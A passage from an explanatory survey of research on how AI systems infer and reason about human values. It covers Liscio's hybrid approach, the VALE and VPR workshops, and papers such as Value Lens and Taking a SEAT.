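In Liscio's approach, people and software infer values together. By 2024, it had led to applications under development for municipal policymaking and for helping diabetes patients change their behaviour. These applications could provide the validation that most of this research lacks if their developers ask residents and patients whether the inferred values are right.

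Researchers from the two fields also meet at workshops. The 2026 *call for papers* for the series Value Engineering in AI (VALE) describes AI that identifies human values, reasons about them and uses them to explain behaviour. VALE 2023 supplied 16 of the articles that Morgan and Wyner reviewed, more than any other source. VPR 2026, a symposium at the University of Sussex in July 2026, was about agents that take values and norms into account and adapt their reasoning to the context.

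Some researchers have started to use the other field's methods. Sascha Ossowski, one of the most frequent authors in Morgan and Wyner's review of formal reasoning, co-wrote *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025), a paper on using large language models to understand human values. In the other direction, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) brought a language study, *Taking a SEAT*, to the 2025 VALE workshop. They tried to predict how individuals interpret values from the same people's annotations of sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics. They describe the study as small and as a foundation for larger ones. If the approach holds up, a multi-agent program could receive the nurse's and the baker's separate readings of "fairness" instead of one majority label for both.
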